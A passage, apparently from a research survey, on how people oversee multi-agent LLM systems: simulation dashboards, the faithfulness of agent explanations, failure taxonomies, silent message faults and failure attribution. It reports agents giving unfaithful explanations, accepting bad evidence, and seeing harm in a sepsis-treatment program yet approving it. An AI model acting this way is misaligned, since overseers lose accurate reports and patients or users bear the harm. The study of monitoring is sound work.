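Each group is a ribbon that runs from left to right. A group's rank each day depends on its social capital, a score that combines participation, consensus and trust. Two ribbons cross when one group overtakes another. The user can add an imaginary event, such as the departure of a key member, and the ribbons then change colour to show whether each group buys, sells or holds. A circular diagram shows how many messages pass between groups. The user can also select a group and a date to read the reasons given for its members'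 actions.

An expert used SocialFiVis to test a policy of rewarding people who kept their tokens. One group, C6, urged everyone to hold while selling its own tokens. Seeing this contradiction requires a display of both messages and trades, because the messages alone would have made C6 look loyal.

The mismatch is real, but the simulation can't support the expert's description of it as deceptive. Cao and colleagues note that the members have no lasting beliefs separate from what they express, so C6 has no private opinion to hide. A language model defined the groups from real chat logs before the run and helped produce templates for their messages. During the run, fixed rules choose each member's posts and trades without calling a language model, so the members are not agents in the sense used here.

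A single procedure produces a simulated member's mood, reasoning and action, so their agreement is unsurprising. It impressed one participant, but it doesn't show that a real member would act for the same reasons.

Cao and colleagues ran the simulation without the imaginary policies and compared it with two real communities. The simulated social capital rose and fell much as the real figures did, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.87, although the simulation took its general activity levels and mood from the real data. The researchers had no real outcomes to compare with the simulated effects of the imaginary policies. They describe the results as aids to thinking, not forecasts.

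Thirteen people evaluated SocialFiVis, including four who had helped to design it. They gave it 4.69 out of 5 for being informative but 3.85 for being intuitive, and those less used to working with data would have preferred a simpler display. The evaluation didn't compare it with another interface, so the ratings don't show whether SocialFiVis is better than ordinary charts.

### Asking and intervening in GOD

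The tools described so far mainly help people study a finished run or set up a new one. *GOD* ("Govern, Observe, and Direct"; Luo and Guan, 2026) presents a control room for a society that is still running. The user can watch a map, pause the simulation, advance it one step at a time, and replay earlier steps. Before each step, an agent receives its location, the agents nearby, recent messages and the latest public event.

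The user has two commands, both in ordinary language. ASK puts a question to one agent, a group or the whole town. It is read-only, so it doesn't change anything in the town. But the agent can see recent questions when it answers, so an earlier question could influence a later answer.

INTERVENE changes the next step, in one of three ways:

- An order to go somewhere goes straight to the software that plans routes.
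- A public event, such as a volcanic eruption, appears in what the agents observe from then on.
- Any other instruction goes into the next prompt of the selected agents.

GOD saves each command with its target, wording, result and time, and displays this record beside the matching step of the replay. Otherwise, a later viewer could mistake an action that was commanded for one the agents chose themselves.

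Luo and Guan tested these commands in 15 runs with 22 agents on a map of a university campus. One run had no event, and the other 14 had one, such as an earthquake warning, a power cut or a false rumour. In each of these 14 runs, the researchers questioned five agents, introduced the event, advanced two steps and questioned the same five again. They then ordered six agents to a particular place and, one step later, asked three of them why they were there. Software checked the results by looking for matching words:

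| Check | Passed | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 78 of 84 | The record gives the ordered place as the agent's location or destination |
| Agent's current state | 169 of 182 | The answer contains a place name or activity from the nearest saved step |
| Event, before it happened | 70 of 70 | The answer denies the event or doesn't mention it |
| Event, after it happened | 74 of 112 | The answer contains a term for the event and doesn't deny it |

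All six movement failures came from one run, in which the route planner could not find a path to the gymnasium. An agent passes the movement check if it has the right destination, even if it never arrives.

Luo and Guan combine the last two rows into 144 of 182 answers, or 79%. This overstates the result for the harder check, after the event, where the share was 66%. The earlier check is easy to pass because an agent that has never heard of an event has little reason to mention it. The 38 failures may include both agents that knew about the event but used other words and agents that ignored it, which word matching can't distinguish.

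Passing the check also shows very little about an agent's reasons. An agent in the library might say it is in the library because Alice invited it. That answer passes the check of the agent's current state because it contains "library", even if Alice never spoke to the agent.

The question about why an agent was in its current place is also flawed, because the researchers had just ordered the agent to go there, and such orders bypass its own decision-making. The answer passed if it mentioned the event, so an agent that said it had come to the library because of the earthquake warning would pass, even though the order had sent it there.

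The record of commands did help with a fault in GOD itself. The first version treated some announcements as movement orders because a Chinese word for "to" or "arrive" is also part of the words for "receive" and "visit". Luo and Guan fixed this and repeated the six affected runs. In another run, six agents accepted a notice meant only for staff, but the next two steps showed no clear sign of it, so an overseer could know that the message had arrived without knowing whether it had any effect.

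The checks show that commands usually reach the right part of the system and that answers usually agree with the saved state on simple facts. The checks used one language model, and Luo and Guan didn't test whether people find GOD usable or whether it helps them understand a society better.

### How people reacted to a simulated team

Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, asked people about a similar display. Their system, VIRT-LAB, lets a user describe a team and its task in ordinary language. The display then shows the agents carrying out the task on a flat map, beside a log of events and a panel of their conversations. Afterwards, the user can interview each agent with a prepared questionnaire or their own questions.

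Twelve people created and watched their own scenarios, such as a rescue from a wildfire. Here are some of their average ratings out of 5:

| Rating | Five novices | Four intermediate users | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Trust in the system | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Willingness to use it again | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

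"Novice" here means someone with little experience of simulations or language-model agents, though at least one had written simulations in code. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the study had no baseline interface to compare against. Still, novices trusted this system most, which is worrying in a tool for non-specialists.

Participants liked the map. One compared it to a video game and said it made different simulations easier to explore. Others wanted to know the language model's inputs and outputs. An intermediate user found that the agents' interview answers "didn't always match what they did", and an expert would have trusted the agents more if their answers had referred to actual events.

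The conversations on the screen could also mislead viewers. Almutairi and colleagues ran a team of five agents that had to find and rescue 35 victims. The team took an average of 731 steps when its members could talk and 718 when they couldn't. Without their memories, the agents needed 1,062 steps. There were only three runs of each kind, and the task was simple, but a viewer watching the busy conversation panel could easily have credited the team's success to the talking.

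The agents' own ratings are also hard to interpret. After simulated rescues, the agents rated their teams on six qualities, including communication, coordination and trust. Their scores were lower than those of people who had done a similar task, and Almutairi and colleagues concluded that the simulated teams worked together less well. That may be true, but language models may also tend to give moderate scores regardless of what happened in the run.

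### Is an agent's explanation evidence?

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which sound convincing, from faithful ones. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as how closely the stated reasoning reflects the way the model made its decision. Overseers need faithful explanations, but a plausible one can easily satisfy them even if it is unfaithful.

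In Smallville, what agents said sometimes differed from what they did. Seven agents were invited to Isabella's party but didn't go. When Park and colleagues asked them why, three mentioned other commitments. One of these was Rajiv, a painter, who said he was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but hadn't planned to go.

Rajiv's answer may be true. But the invitation may have scored too low to be included in his prompt when he planned his day, in which case he never weighed the party against the show. A later question about the party makes the invitation relevant, so the software retrieves it, and the language model generates a reason that fits a busy painter. The real cause would then be a failure to retrieve a memory, which might also explain the four who were interested but had no plan to attend.

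*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It also points out that the same model can give different explanations for the same input. An overseer can repeat a question to check whether the answer is stable, though a stable answer can still be wrong.

Models' descriptions of their general habits are unreliable too. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models said they typically behave with how they behaved on everyday tasks, across 23 kinds of behaviour, such as when an agent asks the user a question. The models' descriptions matched their most common behaviour for only about half of the 23 kinds.

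Explanations do contain some information, though. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict what a model would do, with and without its explanation of an earlier decision. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, though even the best corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. This is a good reason to ask agents for explanations, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is true.

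Better training may not be enough to close the gap. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* reports that models became better at predicting which factors influenced their decisions, with the correlation between predicted and actual influence rising from almost zero to more than 0.66. But the models did not become better at naming those factors in their explanations.

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of 12,278 people from a graduation ceremony. When an agent's situation changes, a language model chooses where the agent should go and gives a reason, and ordinary software moves the agent across the map. Because the model gives the reason when it makes the choice, the reason can't draw on later events. It can still be a poor account of the choice, because the same model produces both.

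Five emergency planners used WhatIf and found weaknesses in their plans they had not recognised before. An agent's stated reason for an action can help planners find such weaknesses even if it is not why the agent acted. If an agent says that it misunderstood an announcement, the planners can reread the wording and decide for themselves whether it is unclear. Finding out why that agent moved requires stronger evidence than its own explanation.

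### Checking an answer against the record

A recorded state can quickly rule out some explanations. To check Rajiv's answer, an overseer would first search his memory stream to see whether he knew about the show before the party. If he did, the overseer would then check the prompt used to plan his day. If the prompt doesn't include the invitation, he can't have turned down the party for the show at that point. If the memory and the invitation are both there, his explanation is possible but unproven.

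This also works for agents that do ordinary jobs. In the online shop, an overseer could ask agent B why it multiplied every price by 100. B might well answer that the prices were in euros and the payment service needed cents. The overseer could then confirm in the log that B had read a price of 19.90, and see that A had since changed the file. The answer would reveal B's outdated assumption, but the overseer would first need a reason to ask about that line of code.

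To show that a supposed cause is probable and not just possible, the overseer has to change it and run the simulation again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to do this for a single agent. The software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that each produces exactly the same result as before. It then replaces the agent's next action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it also does a second run, called a placebo, in which it restores the same moment, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue.

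The placebo is necessary because, as with AGDebugger, a rerun may turn out differently even if nothing has changed. Suppose that an overseer restores the morning of the party 40 times. In 20 reruns, Rajiv has no upcoming show, and he attends the party in 14 of them. In the other 20, nothing has changed, and he attends in four. The estimated effect of the show is

14/20 − 4/20 = 0.5

so removing it raises the chance that he attends by about 50 percentage points. If he attended equally often in both sets, the show would probably not be the reason, however convincing his answer.

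A simulated town suits such tests because its buildings, objects and positions are data that software can save. But the restored town must also contain every agent's memories, and the other agents behave differently from run to run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how closely a restored run matches the original and decide in advance how close the match must be.

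The same paper warns about changing an agent's history while leaving the world as it was. If an overseer deletes the invitation from Rajiv's memory, Isabella still remembers inviting him and may mention it when they meet. The rerun then measures only the effect of the missing memory in a town where the invitation still happened. To learn what would have happened without the invitation, the overseer has to restore the town to a moment before that conversation and prevent it.

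## Which coordination failures can people and software find in the record?

Coordination failures arise between agents. One agent can lose a fact that another needs, or every agent can assume that another will run the final test. The record usually contains some sign of the failure when a message times out or an agent repeats the same step for ten minutes. Failures are much harder to find when every message arrives and looks normal, or when the agents failed to do something necessary.

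### The MAST taxonomy

Researchers often classify these failures with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Six expert annotators studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and arrived at 14 kinds of failure, called modes, in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task, disobeying an assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
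| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly |

In the developers' own counts, specification failures were just over 40% of the total, misalignment between agents about a third, and verification failures less than a quarter. An agent working alone can also disobey its task or repeat itself, so a view of communication between agents is relevant to only some of the listed failures.

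The annotators' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who would agree on half of their labels by chance need to agree on 94% of them to reach 0.88. The annotators refined the definitions over several rounds of comparing their labels, so people who had no part in that work may agree less.

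Later papers give the same codes different meanings. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses code 2.4 for withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for agents whose understandings of the same target have diverged. Code 2.2 means failing to ask for clarification in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), but violating a specification in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*. An overseer who compares failure rates from two tools therefore needs to check the definitions as well as the code numbers.

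The MAST taxonomy also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers agents that keep private information and adds failures that MAST lacks, such as one agent having a capability that the others never discover.

### What four of the modes look like

Each mode leaves a different mark, and some marks are easy to confuse with normal work. These are four examples:

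| Failure | View that would show it | Mark | What the overseer still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | Timeline | The same short sequence recurs in one agent's row | Whether the results change, because repeated editing and testing is normal |
| Withholding information | Temporal network with files | An agent changes a file, and an agent that depends on it neither reads it again nor receives a message | Whether the change mattered |
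| Ignoring another agent's input | Message sequence diagram | A message arrives, and the recipient goes on with something unrelated | What the message asked for |
| Checking too little | Comparison of the plan with the record | No test follows the last change | Whether any earlier test covered the requirement |

Of the four failures, an overseer can find only repetition from the structure of the record alone. To find the other three, the overseer needs to know who depended on what, or has to read the messages.

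Liu and colleagues give an example of ignored input from a team building a file-transfer program. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a way to verify incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted those tests as correct. A message diagram would show a request, some work and an approval in the right order. An overseer would have to read both the request and the tests to find the fault.

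A chain of agents can pass along weak evidence without any break in communication. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, agents had to estimate a probability, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Comparing planned links with recorded ones would have given this run a perfect score, because every handoff took place.

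### When a damaged message looks normal

Messages can also go wrong on their way between agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this by damaging messages on purpose. They first drew up a taxonomy of 29 categories from 31 communication standards and earlier studies. It separates three things that people may confuse when they debug a system:

- **Sources** are the original disturbances, such as a lost network packet or a broken connection. There are 20 of these.
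- **Visible faults** are what the receiving agent experiences, such as a late, missing, repeated or incomplete message. There are seven kinds.
- **Consequences** are what happens to the team's work afterwards. They fall into two groups: problems with execution, such as a failed delegation, and problems with meaning, such as a forgotten constraint.

People and software can't tell the source of a fault such as a timeout from the fault alone, because it can come from packet loss, a reset connection or several other disturbances. The same disturbance can also produce different faults. A fixed delay appeared to the receiver as a late message in 58% of runs and as a timeout in 42%.

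In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave small teams of agents 100 tasks, which involved shopping on test websites, administering those websites, answering questions about a social network, repairing software or doing office work. They used three language models and three team layouts, and ran each combination three times without a fault and three times with each of six faults. To introduce a fault, an interceptor changed a message after the sender produced it and before the receiver could use it. The message was either a request for work or a handoff of evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision. The researchers then confirmed that the fault had reached the receiver and traced its effects through later actions to the final result.

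The interceptor applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of those runs failed. For 8,335 of the failures, the record was complete enough to establish whether anything had signalled the fault at the time. In 1,722 of them, or 20.7%, nothing had. The team carried on and failed later. Such silent failures were far more common with some faults than with others:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
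|---|---|
| Evidence arrives incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with its meaning changed | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives | 0% |
| Evidence misses its deadline | 0% |

A missing message tends to stop the work, which people and software can both notice, but agents can still read an incomplete message and continue working. Incomplete messages caused almost 70% of silent failures. Without them, the overall rate would have been about 8% instead of 20.7%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose to inject, and isn't an estimate of how often agents fail silently in ordinary use.

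In one run, the interceptor removed three required fields from evidence that a worker agent sent to a verifier, and the verifier accepted the message anyway. A network graph of this run would show the expected link from the worker to the verifier at the expected time, followed by the expected link to the agent that made the decision. The damaged message would be a few bytes smaller, but prose messages vary in length, so an overseer would have no reason to inspect it.

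The team's answer in that run was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the task also required supporting evidence. Some silent failures are therefore less serious than the word "failure" suggests, but a wrong answer with the same gap in its evidence would look identical on the graph.

Giving a team a second route for its information makes failures rarer, but the remaining ones are harder to see. In the sequential layout, evidence passes along a single chain. The layout that Zhou and colleagues call "flat" also sends a copy directly to the agent that makes the decision. Among comparable runs, 94.6% failed in the sequential layout and 32.1% in the flat one. The share of runs that failed silently hardly changed, from 17.6% to 16.6%, so silent failures rose from about a fifth of all failures to about half. An overseer who learned from the sequential layout to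 watch for timeouts and errors would miss about half of the failures in the flat one.

Software can catch incomplete messages by checking each one for required fields when it arrives. In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues added such a check and let the team fetch the evidence again if the check failed. When the evidence was incomplete, this raised the success rate from 55.6% to 100%. Fetching again works only while an undamaged source remains, because another copy of damaged evidence has the same gaps.

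The checks also found problems in runs that succeeded. In one set of faulted runs with the flat layout and no protection, every run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. A status view would mark all of these runs as finished. An interaction view could show the overseer how often a team succeeded despite bad evidence if it changed a link's colour whenever a message failed its check. However, this requires messages with defined fields, and most agents write to each other in prose.

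### Checks that nobody makes

A failure can also consist entirely of inaction. One cause is diffusion of responsibility, which social psychologists have found in studies of bystanders. People are less likely to step in during an emergency when others who could do so are present.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect by giving identical tasks to single agents and to teams. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost could then be no lower than

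(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

which made the two goals incompatible. The agents had to decide how many deaths to risk in order to save money.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message one another but shared a workspace. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the task about 30 times for each model and arrangement. The programs written by teams caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than those written by single agents:

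| Model | Team's result compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

A network graph of one of these teams would be a star, with the manager in the center and eight coders around it. Each coder received and finished a task, no messages were lost, and a status view would show all nine agents as finished.

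To find out what the teams had failed to do, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, whether any agent had seen harmful results, and whether any had then tried to fix them. The researchers estimated how much of the difference between single agents and teams remained after accounting for each of these behaviours. Across all five models, the average difference was 24.1 points:

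| Accounting for | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and seeing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, seeing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the difference. This is good evidence that unowned checks matter, but it doesn't prove that they caused 84% of the harm. The researchers controlled whether an agent worked alone or in a team, but not whether it ran a test, and agents that test may also be more careful in other ways. Sonnet also had each run's outcome before it read the transcripts. It had to support each finding with a quotation, which limits the resulting bias but may not remove it.

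In a second task, agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 12.4 points on average, but the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, a share that was not statistically significant. Agents noticed harm in only 7% of the ordinary team runs, compared with 27% for sepsis. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a likely explanation for the sepsis results but only a small part of the explanation for the recommender results.

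Srinivasan and colleagues gave some teams a group chat and had others review each other's work, in some cases with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither change helped consistently, so a busy group chat on an interaction view is poor evidence that anyone has checked the result. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 31.8 percentage points over ordinary teams.

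### Making a missing check visible

A display can show that something is missing only if it has a record of what should be there. The simplest such record is a list of required checks, each with an owner, the version of the work checked, and a link to the evidence. A row without evidence stays open, even if every agent reports being finished. Any later change to the tested files reopens the row.

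Defining what counts as a check matters as much as listing the checks. For the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues counted a test only if an agent ran the complete program on real data and saw what it did. Using invented data or reading another agent's report did not count. Under these rules, the online shop's checkout would have counted as untested, because agent C ran checkout.py with a made-up price of 5.00. The row for "test the checkout with prices from prices.json" would have been empty when B announced that the checkout was finished, and an overseer could have noticed the gap without reading the log or knowing that A had changed the unit.

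The list should also include problems that agents have found but not fixed. In the sepsis task, with other behaviours held constant, the share of cases that the programs caught was 35.8 percentage points higher when an agent had tried to fix a problem. It was 17.6 points lower when an agent had only seen the problem. Agents that saw harm sometimes left it to another agent or argued that it needed no repair. Others did nothing and approved the work, which Srinivasan and colleagues call "silent passthrough". An interface could keep a failed test on the screen until a later test passes or a person dismisses it.

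The record may not show whether an agent that did nothing failed to recognise the harm or decided to ignore it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a trace may not contain the reason for what an agent did.

Vaguer checks are harder to judge, even for experts. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) looked for missing mechanisms in teams that had failed at puzzles and planning tasks. One was grounding, which agents lacked when, for example, they assumed a mapping was correct without checking it. Four expert annotators judged whether grounding was present, and their agreement was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people. An overseer and an agent are more likely to agree on "somebody ran this test on this version" than on "the team checked its assumptions".

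A list can't include a check that nobody has thought of. The agents that got the invoices wrong needed a test of rounding across two steps, which the list's author would have had to foresee.

### Software that names the agent and the step

Reading a trace takes so long that researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis. In automatic failure attribution, software receives the record of a failed run and names the agent at fault and the step where the decisive error occurred. An interface could then highlight that step.

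Two collections of traces from 2025, Who&When and TRAIL, are common starting points. Who&When contains 184 failed runs and tests whether software can find the single decisive error in each. In TRAIL, people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, according to *CatchBench* (2026). That is nearly six errors per trace, so TRAIL tests whether software can find and classify many errors.

Newer collections are meant to fix weaknesses in the old ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with fully observable traces. *Who&When Pro* is much larger, with 12,326 failed runs, and its correct answers come from an experiment instead of human judgment. Its developers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then inserted an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept the run only if the error made it fail, so they knew which step had caused the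 failure.

Simple rules show how hard the original task is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with software that always picks the first or last step. It also tested a text signal, which looks for error messages, repetition and drift away from the task. Who&When has 58 runs from systems that people designed and 126 from systems that an algorithm assembled:

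| Method | Correct step, 58 designed systems | Correct step, 126 assembled systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 30% |
| Text signal | 17% | 13% |
| Always the last step | 12% | – |
| Always the first step | – | 16% |
| Random choice | 4% | 12% |

For the designed systems, GPT-4o found the right step in ten runs, while always choosing the last step was correct in seven.

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-4o by giving it the whole trace at once. In runs from designed systems, GPT-4o named the right agent 60% of the time but the right step only 7% of the time. A run involves 3.6 to 5.7 agents on average and many more steps, so a guess is more likely to be right about the agent. An overseer who learns only which agent is responsible still has to search everything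 that agent did.

These results are for an old model, and specialised software already does better. *AgenTracer* presents a small model trained to find errors in traces. On Who&When, it outperformed the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%. *DeFA* (2026) evaluates the more recent GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. It reports exact matches and also how often an answer falls within one or three steps of the right one. The looser measure suits a monitoring interface, because an overseer who opens a highlighted step can easily check the three steps on either side.

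### What a highlighted step is worth

Suppose a failed run has 24 steps, so a random guess at which step contains the error is right about 4% of the time. An overseer who reads from the beginning and recognises the error on reaching it reads 12.5 steps on average.

With a highlight, the overseer reads that step first. If *p* is the chance that it is the right one and *N* is the number of steps, then with probability 1 − *p* they still have to search the others, which takes *N*/2 steps on average. The expected number is

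1 + (1 − *p*) × *N*/2

The highlight saves time only if *p* is greater than 1/*N*, the accuracy of a random guess. When *p* is 17%, the highlight reduces the average from 12.5 steps to 10.9.

The saving assumes that the overseer can recognise a wrong highlight, which isn't always easy. The last column below assumes that they accept every correct highlight and, by mistake, one in five of the wrong ones:

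| Accuracy of the highlight | Steps read, out of 24 | Share of accepted highlights that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12.2 | 73% |
| 17% | 10.9 | 49% |
| 30% | 9.4 | 32% |
| 60% | 5.8 | 12% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2% |

At 17% accuracy, a fairly careful overseer who accepts a highlight is wrong roughly half the time. The overseer then stops searching and may repair something that wasn't broken, which is worse than losing a little reading time. At 90% accuracy, the highlight saves most of the reading and rarely misleads. An interface that highlights steps should therefore display the method's accuracy on similar runs.

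The calculation also assumes that only one step counts as the right answer. In the online shop, the wrong charge would have been prevented or exposed if A had sent a message, B had looked at the file again, or C had tested with real prices. A benchmark that accepted only A's step would mark answers naming B's or C's step as wrong, though an overseer might find B's step the easiest to fix.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found substantial disagreement among expert annotators about which steps had caused a failure. Language models gave a similar spread of answers when asked several times, and they did well when the scoring allowed for several views. Different models can also give different reasons for the same failure. In an example from *MAESTRO* (2026), an agent replied that its tools could not provide the information it needed. One model judging the failure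 classified it as an empty answer, and another attributed it to a wrong fact. A ranked list of suspicious steps would represent this uncertainty better than a single highlight, and in the shop it could lead the overseer to all three agents.

### Diagnosis from the shape of the team

The arrangement of a team affects which failures are likely. Liu and colleagues compared 851 failed or flawed runs and found different typical problems in each arrangement:

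| Arrangement | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Chain or hierarchy | An agent withholds information or ignores what it receives |
| Centralised | The orchestrator's check no longer matches what the workers are doing |
| Shared message pool | Agents reinterpret earlier messages or depart from the specification |
| Decentralised (from additional runs) | Equal partners wait for each other or confuse their roles |

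This gives an overseer a sensible place to start reading, such as the handoffs in a chain or the orchestrator's final check in a centralised team. But each arrangement in the 851 runs used only one framework, such as ChatDev for chains, Magentic for centralised teams and MetaGPT for message pools, so the frameworks may account for some of the differences. Liu and colleagues report similar patterns in other runs, including a set in which all four arrangements used the same framework.

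They built a diagnostic tool, MAScope, around these patterns. It first identifies which agents pass information to which others, requiring a quotation from the trace for each relationship, and assigns the team to one of the four arrangements. A language model then reads the trace along with that label, the usual frequency of each MAST failure in such teams, and a short description of typical problems. The model gives a yes or no for each of the 14 failure modes but doesn't identify the step where a failure occurred.

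MAScope identified the arrangement correctly in 94% of the 851 runs. When every arrangement used the same framework, which removed clues such as familiar agent names, accuracy fell to 76%. Accuracy was lowest for shared message pools, at 57%.

Liu and colleagues scored the diagnoses with macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the tool reports:

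F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over all 14 modes, so rare failures count as much as common ones. The table compares diagnoses from the trace alone with those that also used the correct arrangement and its typical failures. The researchers had injected failures into the additional runs.

| Runs | Model | Trace alone | With the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
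| 851 main runs | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 main runs | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 additional runs | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 961 additional runs | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The extra information doubled the smaller model's score on the main runs. The score was almost the same, 0.346, when MAScope inferred the arrangement itself. The larger model gained much less, probably because it could already infer the arrangement from the trace. On the additional runs, both models improved only a little, so the doubling may not carry over to other systems.

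MAScope's main practical benefit is its lower cost. A team's arrangement usually stays the same, so MAScope can identify it once and use the smaller model for every later run. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for 1,000 runs, this costs about 6% as much as diagnosing each one with gpt-5.4. The diagnoses still need checking. If about half of the failures a tool reported for a given mode were real, and it found 27% of the real ones, its F1 for that mode would be 0.35. Software this cheap could screen every run and help an overseer decide which traces to open, but a run with no reported failure could easily contain one.

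## How can one person keep up with many agents at once?

The number of agents one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each agent can work alone and how long each interaction with it takes. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. Dashboards and alerts can raise it by helping people notice sooner when an agent needs them. With dozens or hundreds of agents, nobody can look at each one, so the overseer also needs a way to choose which to look at.

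### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

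fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes and each interaction takes 3 minutes, the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While one agent works for 12 minutes, the overseer can spend 3 minutes with each of four others before the first needs attention again.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use a version without the "plus one". They divide the time a robot is active after a command by the interaction time, and they measure fan-out as the average number of active robots. The two versions are compatible. An agent that stops to ask a question is idle for the 3 minutes it takes to get an answer, so it is active for 12 of every 15 minutes. On average, four of the five agents are therefore active, which matches 12/3.

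To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had eight people race to find targets in mazes with up to 18 simulated robots. The controls were the same for three types of robot, but the robots differed in how well they coped with obstacles:

| Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

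Interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out. If the formula holds, interaction effort should depend on the controls and not on the robot. The three values did not differ significantly.

The display also affected fan-out. In another race, people used a lower-resolution screen and had to scroll to see the whole maze. Fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97, although the robots were just as capable as before.

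Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. It includes finding the robot that needs help, recalling its situation, working out what to do and giving the command. Finding the robot and recalling its situation take longer when there are more robots to search through and remember. In a race with robots of different speeds, interaction effort rose from 2.5 when people kept 1.6 robots active to 3.5 when they kept 4.4 active. An estimate based on two agents will therefore probably be too optimistic for ten.

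The formula can give absurd results for agents that work alone for a long time. An agent that needs 3 minutes of attention every four hours would have a fan-out of 240/3 + 1 = 81, but nobody could check four hours of its work in 3 minutes. Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep running, so it can be very high for someone who approves everything without reading it.

### The cost of waiting

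Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

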